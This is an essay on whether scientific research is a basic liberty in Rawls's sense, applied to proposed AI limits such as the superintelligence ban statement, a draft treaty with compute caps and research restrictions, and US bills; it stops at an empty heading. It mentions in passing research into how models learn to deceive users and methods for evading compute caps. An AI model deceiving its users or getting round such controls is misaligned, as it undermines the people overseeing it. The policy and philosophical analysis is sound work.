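# Freedom of scientific inquiry as a basic liberty, and limits on AI research

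## What makes a liberty basic

Freedom of scientific inquiry, or research freedom, is the freedom to choose questions, investigate them and publish the results without legal prohibition. Democracies value this freedom but also limit it. For example, a doctor may not test a drug on patients without their consent, however much she might learn from the trial. These limits are again under debate because some researchers and legislators want the law to halt, license or cap AI experiments they consider dangerous. How strong a justification such laws need depends on what kind of freedom research freedom is.

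Suppose a scientist wants to train a large AI model to find out how models of that size learn to deceive their users, but a new law forbids it. If she has only an interest in running the experiment, as a builder has an interest in putting up a tower, the government may weigh her loss, and the loss of whatever she would have found out, against the danger. The law is fair if the danger is great enough. But if she has a basic liberty to run the experiment, then on the best-known account of basic liberties, the government may not justify the ban this way. Even if it could prove that the ban leaves everybody better off, including the scientist, the ban would be unjust unless it protected another basic liberty.

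The account comes from *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), a lecture in which the American philosopher John Rawls revised part of his book *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

### The first principle and the list

Rawls's theory, justice as fairness, has two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to "a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties", provided everyone else can have the same scheme. The second requires that jobs and offices be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and that any remaining social and economic inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the worst off. If the two conflict, the first takes priority. Rawls defends these principles by asking what representatives would agree to in an "original position", where they don't know the wealth, religion or talents of the people they represent.

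Rawls specifies the basic liberties by a list, which he draws up partly from the record of democratic constitutions. The list includes freedom of thought and liberty of conscience; the political liberties, such as voting and standing for office, and freedom of association; the liberties that go with the freedom and integrity of the person; and the rights that make up the rule of law. He gives no priority to liberty in general. He keeps the list short because each addition weakens the protection of the liberties already on it and brings back the "indeterminate and unguided balancing problems" that the list was meant to avoid.

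Scientific research is not on Rawls's list of basic liberties. A defender of research freedom has to show that one of the listed liberties covers it or argue for a longer list. In *Rethinking Rawls's Theory of Liberty and Rights*, the philosopher James Nickel (1994) interprets freedom of thought and conscience as including inquiry, along with belief, expression and association. This supports the defender's case, but leaves open whether "inquiry" includes laboratory experiments as well as reading and study.

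*A Theory of Justice* called for the most extensive total system of basic liberties, which Rawls later changed to a "fully adequate" scheme. He did so in response to a 1973 review by H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, who found two gaps in the book. It did not properly explain why people in the original position would put these liberties ahead of everything else, and it gave legislators and judges no usable test for specifying the liberties and settling conflicts between them. "As much liberty as possible" is not a usable test because it treats every use of a liberty as equal to every other, and Rawls conceded that it works only in the simplest cases. His lecture tries to fill both gaps with a single conception of what a citizen is.

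### Two moral powers and two fundamental cases

Citizens, on this conception, have two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice: they can understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and want to keep to them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which means that they can form a view of what makes life worthwhile, revise it, and pursue it sensibly. Anyone who has both to a minimum degree counts as an equal citizen, and differences in talent above that minimum make no difference to the status. (So if research freedom is a basic liberty, it belongs to the amateur as fully as to the professor.)

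For Rawls, a liberty is basic if it protects the use of the two moral powers in what he calls the two fundamental cases. In the first, citizens use their sense of justice to judge their society's policies and its basic structure, which includes its constitution, economic system and property law. The political liberties and freedom of thought protect this use. In the second, people form a conception of the good and live by it over a whole life, protected by liberty of conscience and freedom of association. Rawls says that people revising their ends must be free to make mistakes. The other liberties on his list support these, since slaves and people whom the police can lock up at will cannot make much use of a free press or liberty of conscience.

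Nickel objects to both cases. He thinks the political case is too narrow. Arguing about foreign policy, the environment or injustice in another country does not concern the justice of one's own basic structure, so it would count for less than arguing about the tax system, which he finds hard to believe. He thinks the case of the good life is too wide, since almost anything a person does could be part of pursuing a conception of the good. He would give most weight to the liberties behind choices that affect a person's whole life, such as a partner, an occupation or a religious outlook. On his test, the decision to become a scientist matters a great deal, but it is less clear that any one experiment does. He also argues for a third moral power, the capacity for productive work, because cooperation for mutual benefit presupposes people who can produce benefits. Recognizing this power would give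 more weight to economic liberties generally, presumably including those involved in a scientist's work.

*What Are Basic Liberties?* raises a different objection, to the word "necessary". It reads Rawls as counting a liberty as basic only if it is necessary for the social conditions in which citizens can fully use their moral powers in one of the two cases. Yet people in Britain before universal suffrage had developed political judgment without equal basic liberties, and progress depended on that judgment. Lacking a liberty usually makes people less likely to exercise their moral powers, but does not make it impossible. The paper argues that strict necessity excludes even some freedoms of movement that ought to be basic, and proposes a test of probability instead. Because political satire can fail that test too, the paper also allows liberties to be protected under the principle that political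 power must be legitimate. The choice of test could decide whether freedom of research is basic. Hardly any experiment is strictly necessary for anyone to judge a constitution, but a general freedom to investigate might well make good judgment more likely.

### Priority

The priority of liberty is the rule that a basic liberty may be limited only for the sake of basic liberties, not for the general good. A state may not take the vote from a group to stop it from blocking policies that would help the economy grow, or run a discriminatory draft in wartime to raise an army with the least disruption. Rawls adds that the rule holds even when the people whose liberty the state limits are the ones who gain.

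*The Priority of Liberty*, by the political theorist Robert Taylor (2014), gives two examples of laws that serve the second principle of justice but that the priority of liberty rules out, however large the benefit. One bans advocating racist and sexist doctrines, on the ground that employers who absorb them will hire unfairly. The other bans preaching poverty and simplicity, on the ground that converts will produce less and leave less to share with the poor.

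Nickel lists the advancement of scientific knowledge, along with greater prosperity, among the goods for which a state may not sacrifice a basic liberty. The argument that research deserves protection because it yields cures and inventions is therefore weaker than its supporters may hope. Those are public benefits, and a freedom that rests on public benefits can be overridden for the sake of larger ones.

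Taylor calls it the "inference fallacy" to conclude that a liberty must come before everything else because what it serves is highly valuable. The extreme importance of research is therefore not enough to give freedom of research priority. Taylor argues that Rawls commits the same fallacy. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls defended priority partly because equal liberties support self-respect. But a small restraint that applied equally to everyone, such as a ban on denying the Holocaust, would hardly damage anybody's self-respect, so the argument supports giving the liberties great weight but not absolute priority. Brian Barry called the whole idea of priority "outlandishly extreme". Taylor thinks that one defence survives. If people's highest interest is in being free to form and revise their own ends, and they would give up none of that freedom for any amount of other goods, then the liberties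 they need in order to do so have the same priority. A defender of research freedom who borrows this argument has to show that research is indispensable to forming one's ends, which is much harder than showing that it is useful.

Someone may also reject the starting point and hold that all human interests can be traded against one another at some rate. Rawls admits that the discussion then reaches an impasse. He can only show that his scheme as a whole is workable and fits the convictions of a democratic society better than its rivals. This admission matters to the many people who write about AI risk in terms of expected costs and benefits.

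Basic liberties are not absolute. They can conflict, and each may have to be limited so that all fit together. The rule also presupposes reasonably favourable conditions, meaning that a society has the institutions and wealth to make the liberties effective. Rawls thought that the United States plainly met them. Even the content of a protected liberty may be given up where that is necessary to prevent a greater loss to the basic liberties themselves, though a grave emergency is not enough on its own. A government that wants to stop a basic kind of research must therefore say which liberty the research endangers. The claim that the research could help someone seize power and end elections is at least the right sort of reason, if true, but the claim that it could wreck the economy is not.

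### Central range, regulation and restriction

Each basic liberty has a central range, the core uses that institutions must protect for citizens to develop and exercise the two moral powers. For Rawls, the central range of political speech is the free public use of reason about the justice of society's institutions and policies. He identifies it using three fixed points from constitutional history: criticising the government is not a crime, the state does not censor the press in advance except in special cases, and people may openly advocate revolution.

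A liberty's central range can be narrower than its name suggests. The right to personal property is basic because people need some material independence and self-respect, but this basic right does not cover owning means of production, which each society may decide whether to allow. A scientist who owns a warehouse full of AI chips therefore probably could not appeal to it against limits on her research.

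Within this framework, a government can regulate a liberty, by ordering how people use it, or restrict it, by denying part of its content or central range. The standard illustration is a debate in which the chairman lets one person speak at a time and stops each speaker after ten minutes. The speakers lose something, but without rules of order nobody could follow the discussion, and the rules favour no opinion. A rule that nobody may argue for socialism would be a restriction, even if it left every speaker with more time. Regulation is compatible with the priority of liberty, and the liberties could not work without it.

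Discussing limits on campaign spending, Rawls sets three conditions that rules must meet to count as regulation. They must not restrict the content of speech, they must not put an undue burden on any political group, and they must be a rational way to achieve their purpose, which in this case is to give every citizen a fair chance to influence politics. He does not require the least restrictive rule possible, since nobody may know which one that is. But a rule becomes unreasonable once people know of a much less restrictive one that is available and works as well.

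Taylor offers a practical test for distinguishing regulation from restriction, which is whether the state could make up for the loss. A state that closes a square to demonstrators can open another or pay for other outlets, but if it forbids a topic, funding discussion of other topics doesn't make up for the loss. Applied to science, a rule that a researcher must train her model in a secure building or wait her turn for a public computer looks like regulation, while a law against studying how models learn to deceive looks like restriction. A cap on model size is harder to classify because it applies regardless of topic, yet some questions may be impossible to answer with models below the cap.

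### Significance

Some uses of a basic liberty matter more than others, and Rawls measures this by their "significance". A particular liberty is more significant the more essential it is to the full and informed exercise of the moral powers in one of the two fundamental cases, or to protecting that exercise. The law may punish defamation of a private person, even though it is speech, because it has no significance for judging the basic structure and it wrongs somebody. Nickel applies the measure to freedom of movement, ranking travel to a political rally or a polling station high and a sightseeing trip to the Grand Canyon low.

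"Research" is therefore too broad a category to judge as a whole. An experiment that tests whether a welfare office's software treats claimants equally bears directly on the justice of institutions, while one that makes a video game run faster does not. Even if research freedom is a basic liberty, much research could still fall outside the protected core because it is not significant enough.

### What protects the other liberties

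Liberties that are not on the list still have some protection. Rawls recognises a general presumption against limiting conduct by law without sufficient reason, so whoever wants a limit must justify it. Public benefit can override this presumption, but not the priority of the basic liberties. Whether the benefit is sufficient depends on the remaining requirements of justice.

Rawls uses advertising as an example of a liberty that is not basic. In his view, the law may forbid job advertisements that exclude applicants by race or sex, and it may require warnings on labels. It may also punish false claims about a product, though never false philosophical or religious doctrines. He considers much brand advertising by large firms wasteful, and he would let the legislature encourage firms to agree to spend less on it and then enforce the agreement. The law could not enforce such an agreement if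 the right to advertise were basic, because basic liberties are inalienable and a contract that waives one has no legal force. If AI research is an ordinary liberty, a pact among companies to stop training larger models could be binding in the same way. If it is a basic liberty, a court could not hold a scientist to her promise never to run a certain experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the confidentiality clauses that industrial scientists sign.

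Nickel describes a further layer of protection, which he calls structural. No constitution lists the liberty to wear a Tarzan suit in public, but a man who does so still has some protection because the police may not jail him arbitrarily, his neighbours may not beat him up, and he can vote, campaign and go to court against a dress code. Most liberties that people care about depend on protection of this kind, since a list long enough to include them all would lose its force. Even if her experiment has no special standing, the scientist would have this protection too, because she keeps the basic liberty to criticise the ban in public and organise against it.

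For the law that stops her experiment, the possible answers come to this:

| Status of research freedom | What could justify the ban | What the government may do short of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Only the protection of basic liberties; no gain in wealth or welfare is enough | Regulate when, where and how she works, if the central range stays intact |
| Basic in part (for example, asking and publishing are basic, but only some experiments are) | If her experiment falls in the basic part, only the protection of basic liberties; if not, a sufficient public reason | Regulate the basic part; limit the rest where the public benefit is good enough |
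| Not basic | A sufficient public reason, which the government has to supply | License, tax or cap the work, again for sufficient reason |

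## What AI researchers would be forbidden to do

Proposals to limit AI research forbid very different acts, so a law could abolish one part of research freedom and leave another intact. For example, a rule against selling a finished model leaves a scientist free to build and study it, but a rule against publishing a training method can stop her before she has used a computer.

### A ban on superintelligence

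In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Governments could lift the ban only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable and there was "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the broadcaster Steve Bannon (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

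The statement does not specify which acts count as development. The institute defines superintelligence a little more loosely, as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce such a system. A legislature that adopted the statement would still have to decide which experiments to stop.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the proposal, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The demand for scientific consensus fits his reading, but the demand for public buy-in fits it less well, because people might still refuse their consent after scientists had agreed that the danger was past, perhaps out of fear for their jobs. That refusal might justify keeping the ban if research freedom is an ordinary liberty, but could not if it is a basic liberty.

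Lord Hunt, a former British minister, wants the United Kingdom to lead negotiations on an international moratorium on superintelligence, and cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. His *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* mostly discusses halting development, although the title refers to research. The two differ because a scientist can study how a superintelligent system might behave without trying to build one. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders wants superintelligence banned, but Congress had no timetable for a vote as of September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

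### Caps on training and chips

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, published a full draft treaty for a possible ban, with commentary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states and run its executive council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

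The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since no one can safely test for that, the draft relies on numerical limits and presumes that anyone who exceeds them without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This presumption would apply to a scientist who exceeded a limit out of curiosity as well as to a company racing to build superintelligence.

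The limits on training count FLOP, the arithmetic operations that a computer performs during a training run:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must hand over the code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total computation. Training may begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an official list.
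- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.

A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. It is aimed at powerful models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) are already on the internet and could not be recalled under any treaty.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation went into it. They use computation as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

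The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, to be housed in a declared facility under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

To see what these numbers mean for a researcher, one can estimate the size of a training run with a common rule of thumb:

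FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. The factor of six counts the operations per parameter for each token: about two to process the token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations. The last column below uses the paper's assumption that 16 H100s run at half their top speed in a low-precision number format.

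| Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Status under the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.5 trillion | 9 × 10^21 | Free | About a week |
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Needs approval | About two months |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Banned | Over 12 years |

The chip rule makes the ban on the largest runs hard to evade, but a patient researcher with unmonitored chips could complete the middle run illegally. Someone who downloaded a 70-billion-parameter model would need approval to post-train it on more than about 24 billion tokens and would have to stop at about 240 billion.

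The upper limit is well below the compute used to train the most capable general-purpose models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The draft would therefore forbid scientists from repeating training runs that others had completed and described in print.

The coalition's technical body could make exceptions and authorise larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A scientist who wants to learn how large models come to deceive their users might get this authorisation, but she would have no right to it, and either the American or the Chinese government could veto it.

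### Restricted research

A cap on computation does not touch someone working out a better training method on a whiteboard. Article VIII of the draft does. It restricts research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, and it names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or greatly reduce the computation it needs
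- methods for training a model across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the caps
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would then classify each restricted topic as "controlled" or "prohibited". Scientists could pursue controlled topics under monitoring, with their work open to the office's review, but could not pursue prohibited ones. The draft does not say which topics belong in which class, and the office could propose moving the boundary as the science changed. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body could move it for thirty days without waiting for the executive council to agree. A doctoral student's thesis topic might therefore become illegal halfway through the work.

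The draft covers much more than experiments. States must not assist prohibited research, including by teaching, publishing, funding or supervising it, and the commentary makes each state responsible for preventing these acts on its territory. Governments would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. Under the commentary, the prohibition could also be extended to approaches that need few AI chips, including AI modelled on the brain and older methods based on explicit rules.

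The draft exempts and encourages application-specific work, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and robots built for a particular task. The exemption holds only if the work does not advance general cognitive abilities, which is hard to predict. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper about machine translation. An office applying Article VIII at the time would probably have classed that project as an application. Yet the design cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The office would have to monitor applied research too to catch similar inventions.

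Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think it necessary because better algorithms would otherwise undo the caps on training. If past trends continue, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability will fall by a factor of three each year. After a little over four years, a developer could match a model that once took 10^24 FLOP with less than 10^22, the threshold below which training is unrestricted. A week on half a million dollars' worth of chips could then produce a model that the treaty was written to prevent. The coalition could keep lowering the thresholds, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

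The argument supports a ban on research only if no milder measure would do. Four months before the November draft, three members of the same team outlined a possible alternative in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips. They thought it might delay dangerous AI by decades even without restrictions on algorithmic research, depending on how soon governments acted. The November draft lets chip production continue under monitoring because the chips could bring benefits. If research freedom is a basic liberty and the chip moratorium would work as well, this is the wrong choice, and governments would have to give up new chips before the freedom to publish.

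Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions on research when, among other things, researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They think this could take decades, longer than many scientific careers.

### What the US government has done and may do

American policy has so far focused on finished models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call reported.

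On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that the administration in effect already runs a licensing system, in which a developer needs official approval before releasing an advanced model. Such a system can interrupt research even though it regulates products, because outside scientists can study a closed model only while its developer lets them use it.

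Hashim and colleagues compare the three main proposals before Congress, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which would give the administration's current practice a basis in statute. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, from July, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Under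 Rawls's rule, property damage alone could not justify limiting a basic liberty. This is a minor problem for a bill about transparency and audits, but it would be a larger one for a bill that used the same definition to forbid experiments.

The SAFE AI Act would regulate more of what happens inside the laboratory. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and have since released a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues explain that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. A company's own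 scientists might therefore have to wait for the evaluators before using a new model in their research.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, hold developers to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs used to build frontier models. Those inputs could include computation, so the regulator might cap compute without another vote in Congress. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would forbid one method of research, but people could still investigate the same questions themselves. The emergency power would start almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months.

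A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would forbid nothing. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct the same federal centre to track how AI systems research and develop their successors.

### Limits agreed among the laboratories

Some of the people these limits would bind have asked for them. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", which Fortune (2026) described as a request for government help in building tools to slow development if that became necessary. The signatories did not ask for an immediate halt.

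On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want to keep building smarter AI, but say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the plan as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if the safeguards have to pass a real test, though the plan does allow the limits to rise.

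One proposed measure of a model's ability is perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and if the probability is one in five, the perplexity is 5. In general, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. Lower scores are better, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

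A limit on measured ability would let scientists go on inventing and publishing methods, provided nobody trained a model past the limit. A better algorithm would only help a laboratory reach that limit sooner. Under a cap on FLOP, however, a better algorithm yields a more capable model from the same legal amount of computation, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict algorithms as well.

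This advantage depends on the measure. Perplexity reflects only how well a model predicts text, and a laboratory can make a model better at tasks without making it better at prediction, for example by training it further with rewards for success. A laboratory could then comply with the limit while its models became much more capable, and regulators would again have a reason to control training methods.

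The agreement would also begin as a promise between companies. If research freedom is a basic liberty, then on Rawls's account the law could not enforce that promise.

The table sorts the proposals by the acts they cover. Only the treaty draft expressly covers ideas and publication. In the table, "ideas" means working out a method without running it, and "release" means letting people outside the laboratory use a model.

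| Proposal | Ideas | Publication | Experiments | Training scale | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Unclear | Unclear | Those that count as developing superintelligence | No number given | Superintelligence only |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Yes, if the topic is prohibited | Yes, including teaching | Yes, if the topic is prohibited; monitored if controlled | Banned above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22 | Superintelligence only; existing models stay in use |
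| Chip moratorium outlined by Barnett and colleagues | No | No | Only through the supply of chips | Only through the supply of chips | No |
| US executive action, 2026 | No | No | Only outside research that needs access to the model | No | Yes, in practice |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No | No | No | No | Government may block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | No | No | No | No | Approval needed |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | No | No | Tests before internal use; possible ban on fully automated research | Regulator may set bounds | Government may block dangerous models |
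| Altman and Brockman's proposal | No | No | Only training past the agreed limit | Indirectly, through a limit on ability | Indirectly, through the same limit |

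## The case that research freedom is a basic liberty

A ban on an experiment may deprive the public of a cure or an invention. To establish that research freedom is a basic liberty, defenders have to show that the ban also wrongs the scientist, whatever the public gains or loses. They have tried to support this claim with John Stuart Mill's account of liberty, the value of autonomy and Rawls's description of what citizens need.

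### Mill on scientific opinion

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, never for his own good. This leaves each person a sphere of liberty, which begins with what Mill called the inward domain of consciousness. In that domain he demanded "absolute freedom of opinion and sentiment on all subjects", including scientific, moral and theological ones.

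Mill classes scientific and theological opinions together, which gives defenders of research freedom a direct way to connect it to Rawls's list of basic liberties. Liberty of conscience is already on that list, and a state that respects the priority of liberty may not ban a theological opinion to make its citizens richer. If the same liberty covers opinions about physics or machine learning, the state may not ban them for that reason either.

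Mill admitted that the freedom to publish opinions might seem to fall under a different principle from freedom of thought, because publishing affects other people. He kept both in the same sphere because the freedom to publish matters almost as much as freedom of thought, rests largely on the same reasons and is "practically inseparable" from it. A state can burn people's books and still leave them to their beliefs, but people are fallible and find many of their mistakes by showing their reasoning to others. A mathematician who may not show a proof to anyone is less likely to learn that one of its steps fails. In *Freedom of Thought* (2020), an issue of Social Philosophy & Policy, the philosopher Daniel Jacobson defends Mill's claim and the absolutism that he thinks it entails.

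The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have states stop people from teaching or publishing prohibited AI methods. If Mill is right, this would interfere with people's freedom to think about the methods as well as to talk about them.

Mill offers less protection for experiments. His sphere of liberty also includes the freedom to combine with others and the freedom of tastes and pursuits, which lets people plan their lives to suit their own character even if their neighbours think them foolish. A life of research is plainly a pursuit, but Mill protected pursuits only so long as they do not harm others, and harm includes more than damage to basic liberties. A government could therefore cite a threat to people's livelihoods as a reason to stop a training run under Mill's principle, but not under Rawls's rule if the run were part of a basic liberty.

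Mill also did not base his argument on abstract right. He treated utility as "the ultimate appeal on all ethical questions", though he meant utility founded on the permanent interests of human beings who can improve. A freedom justified this way might be outweighed by a large enough gain elsewhere. A follower of Mill can reply that people do best under a rule that admits no exceptions, but that is a prediction about consequences, and somebody who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will predict otherwise.

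In *Freedom of Thought*, his introduction to the same journal issue, David Schmidtz argues against exceptions on other grounds. He considers a thought experiment in which one day of censorship would stop the universe from blowing up. He denies that such a case could justify giving a government the power to censor, because the government will inevitably come to see investigative reporters as a security risk. He thinks people wrongly infer from needing a right that they may set it aside whenever they need something else more. People who warn of extinction from AI are making a forecast rather than posing a thought experiment, so their claim deserves an answer based on evidence. But Schmidtz's worry about who would hold the power still applies, for instance to an office that can prohibit AI topics.

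### Autonomy and the freedom to think

A person who lives autonomously has examined her goals and pursues them for her own reasons. Without knowledge, she cannot judge whether a goal is worth having or work out how to reach it. Knowledge is therefore part of what makes her free, and a state that forbids her to seek it damages that freedom.

The philosopher of science Torsten Wilholt sets out this argument in Forschung & Lehre (2012), a German magazine for academics, and quotes a bold version of it from the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte. Fichte thought people must be free to think and to seek knowledge before they can call themselves independent beings. From this he inferred a human right to investigate every possible object of thought, in every direction and without limit, which would rule out any list of prohibited AI topics.

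In an earlier paper, *Scientific Autonomy and Planned Research* (2006), Wilholt connects the argument with the Prussian reformer Wilhelm von Humboldt. Humboldt held that the true purpose of human beings is to develop all their powers in proportion, and that freedom is the first condition for doing so. Wilholt grants that this principle gives individuals an extensive right to seek knowledge, as long as they respect other rights.

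The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner also starts from the mind, connecting academic freedom with creativity through the mind's independence. Other writers who connect the two usually appeal to progress. Her approach better suits the case for a basic liberty because it does not justify the freedom by its public benefit.

None of this shows that freedom of thought is basic in Rawls's sense. Lucas Swaine (2018), in *Freedom of Thought as a Basic Liberty*, notes that its status is far from obvious, though liberals and human rights declarations often praise it. He gives three reasons for counting it as basic. Thinking is so central to human life that someone who literally did not think would sleepwalk through life, cut off from other people. Freedom of thought also helps establish and sustain other crucial rights. Finally, people value being able to develop and experience their thoughts without undue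 influence from others.

Swaine is writing about thought, so a defender of research must add that thinking about the world requires facts. Somebody who wonders whether a machine could understand language can make only limited progress by thinking alone. If freedom of thought includes the freedom to settle such questions, it has to include some freedom to gather evidence.

Frederick Schauer (2020), in *Freedom of Thought?*, doubts that freedom of thought is a separate freedom. He asks what it would mean to threaten it, and how it differs from liberty in general. A tyrant cannot control thought directly, so he has to punish speech, seize books and break up meetings. If other liberties already forbid each of these acts, freedom of thought adds no further protection, and appealing to it does not strengthen a claim to research freedom.

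The trial of Socrates suggests an answer. Athens charged him with impiety as well as with corrupting the young. In a later work, Swaine finds evidence in the surviving reports of a concern with what Socrates thought, as well as with what he said and how he worshipped. Scholars disagree about whether the charge concerned his beliefs. Even if it did, the example is an awkward one for defending scientific research, because the more a freedom concerns private thought, the less it has to do with laboratory work.

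The draft treaty is a better example, because its restrictions on research would apply to someone who worked out a training method at a whiteboard, even if she never ran it or showed it to anyone. Without publication or an experiment, neither freedom of speech nor a right to experiment obviously covers her. If the state may not stop her, the natural explanation is freedom of thought. The treaty's compliance interviews raise the same problem, since an official who asks a scientist what she has been working out in private comes close to policing thought.

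### Inquiry as a calling

For Rawls, a conception of the good includes a person's aims and attachments, along with a religious, philosophical or moral view of her relation to the world that makes sense of them. Liberty of conscience protects such views. Representatives in the original position do not know whether the people they represent belong to the majority faith or to a small sect. They could gamble that those people are in the majority and accept less freedom for minorities, but Rawls thinks that doing so would show that they did not understand what a conviction is.

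A defender can extend this reasoning to science. Some people understand their lives through trying to find out how the world works, much as a nun understands hers through prayer. Suppose a researcher has spent thirty years studying what a mind is and now thinks she can find out only by building artificial ones. Offering her a higher national income in return for stopping would be like offering the nun a pension to stop praying. The representatives do not know whether they speak for such a person, so they would have to protect her too.

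Rawls gives a further ground for liberty of conscience that fits inquiry even more closely. In his view, people may want to understand why their beliefs are true and their ends good, as well as to have true beliefs and good ends. Borrowing from Mill, he says they may want to make their conception of the good their own instead of taking it ready-made from society. A scientist who refuses to take an answer on authority has the same attitude. Rawls adds that nobody should criticise those who take their beliefs on faith, so this ground protects inquiry without ranking it above tradition.

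The comparison with religion has weak points. Unlike Mill, Rawls does not list scientific views alongside religious, philosophical and moral ones. This may not matter much, since what a mind is and whether a machine could have one are philosophical questions as well as scientific ones. Rawls's treatment of work is a greater problem. In his list of primary goods, the things citizens need whatever their ends, he puts free choice of occupation under a separate heading from the basic liberties. If research is an occupation, the freedom to pursue it has a lower status than those liberties. Someone who defends it as a basic liberty has to argue that, for some people, research is also a matter of conviction, as the priesthood is.

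The comparison may also justify too many basic liberties. Rawls's state does not judge conceptions of the good that stay within the limits of justice, so a scientist cannot claim that her calling is nobler than a mountaineer's. If a strong sense of vocation were enough, a builder determined to put up a tower would have a basic liberty to do so, and Nickel's complaint that almost anything can be part of pursuing the good would fully apply.

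The best reply from those who defend research freedom as a basic liberty is that research can change how a person understands all her other goals, while building a tower is only one of those goals. This argument would protect research into how minds work much better than work on getting more usable chips from each silicon wafer. Much of an AI company's daily work would fall outside it.

### Two ways onto the list

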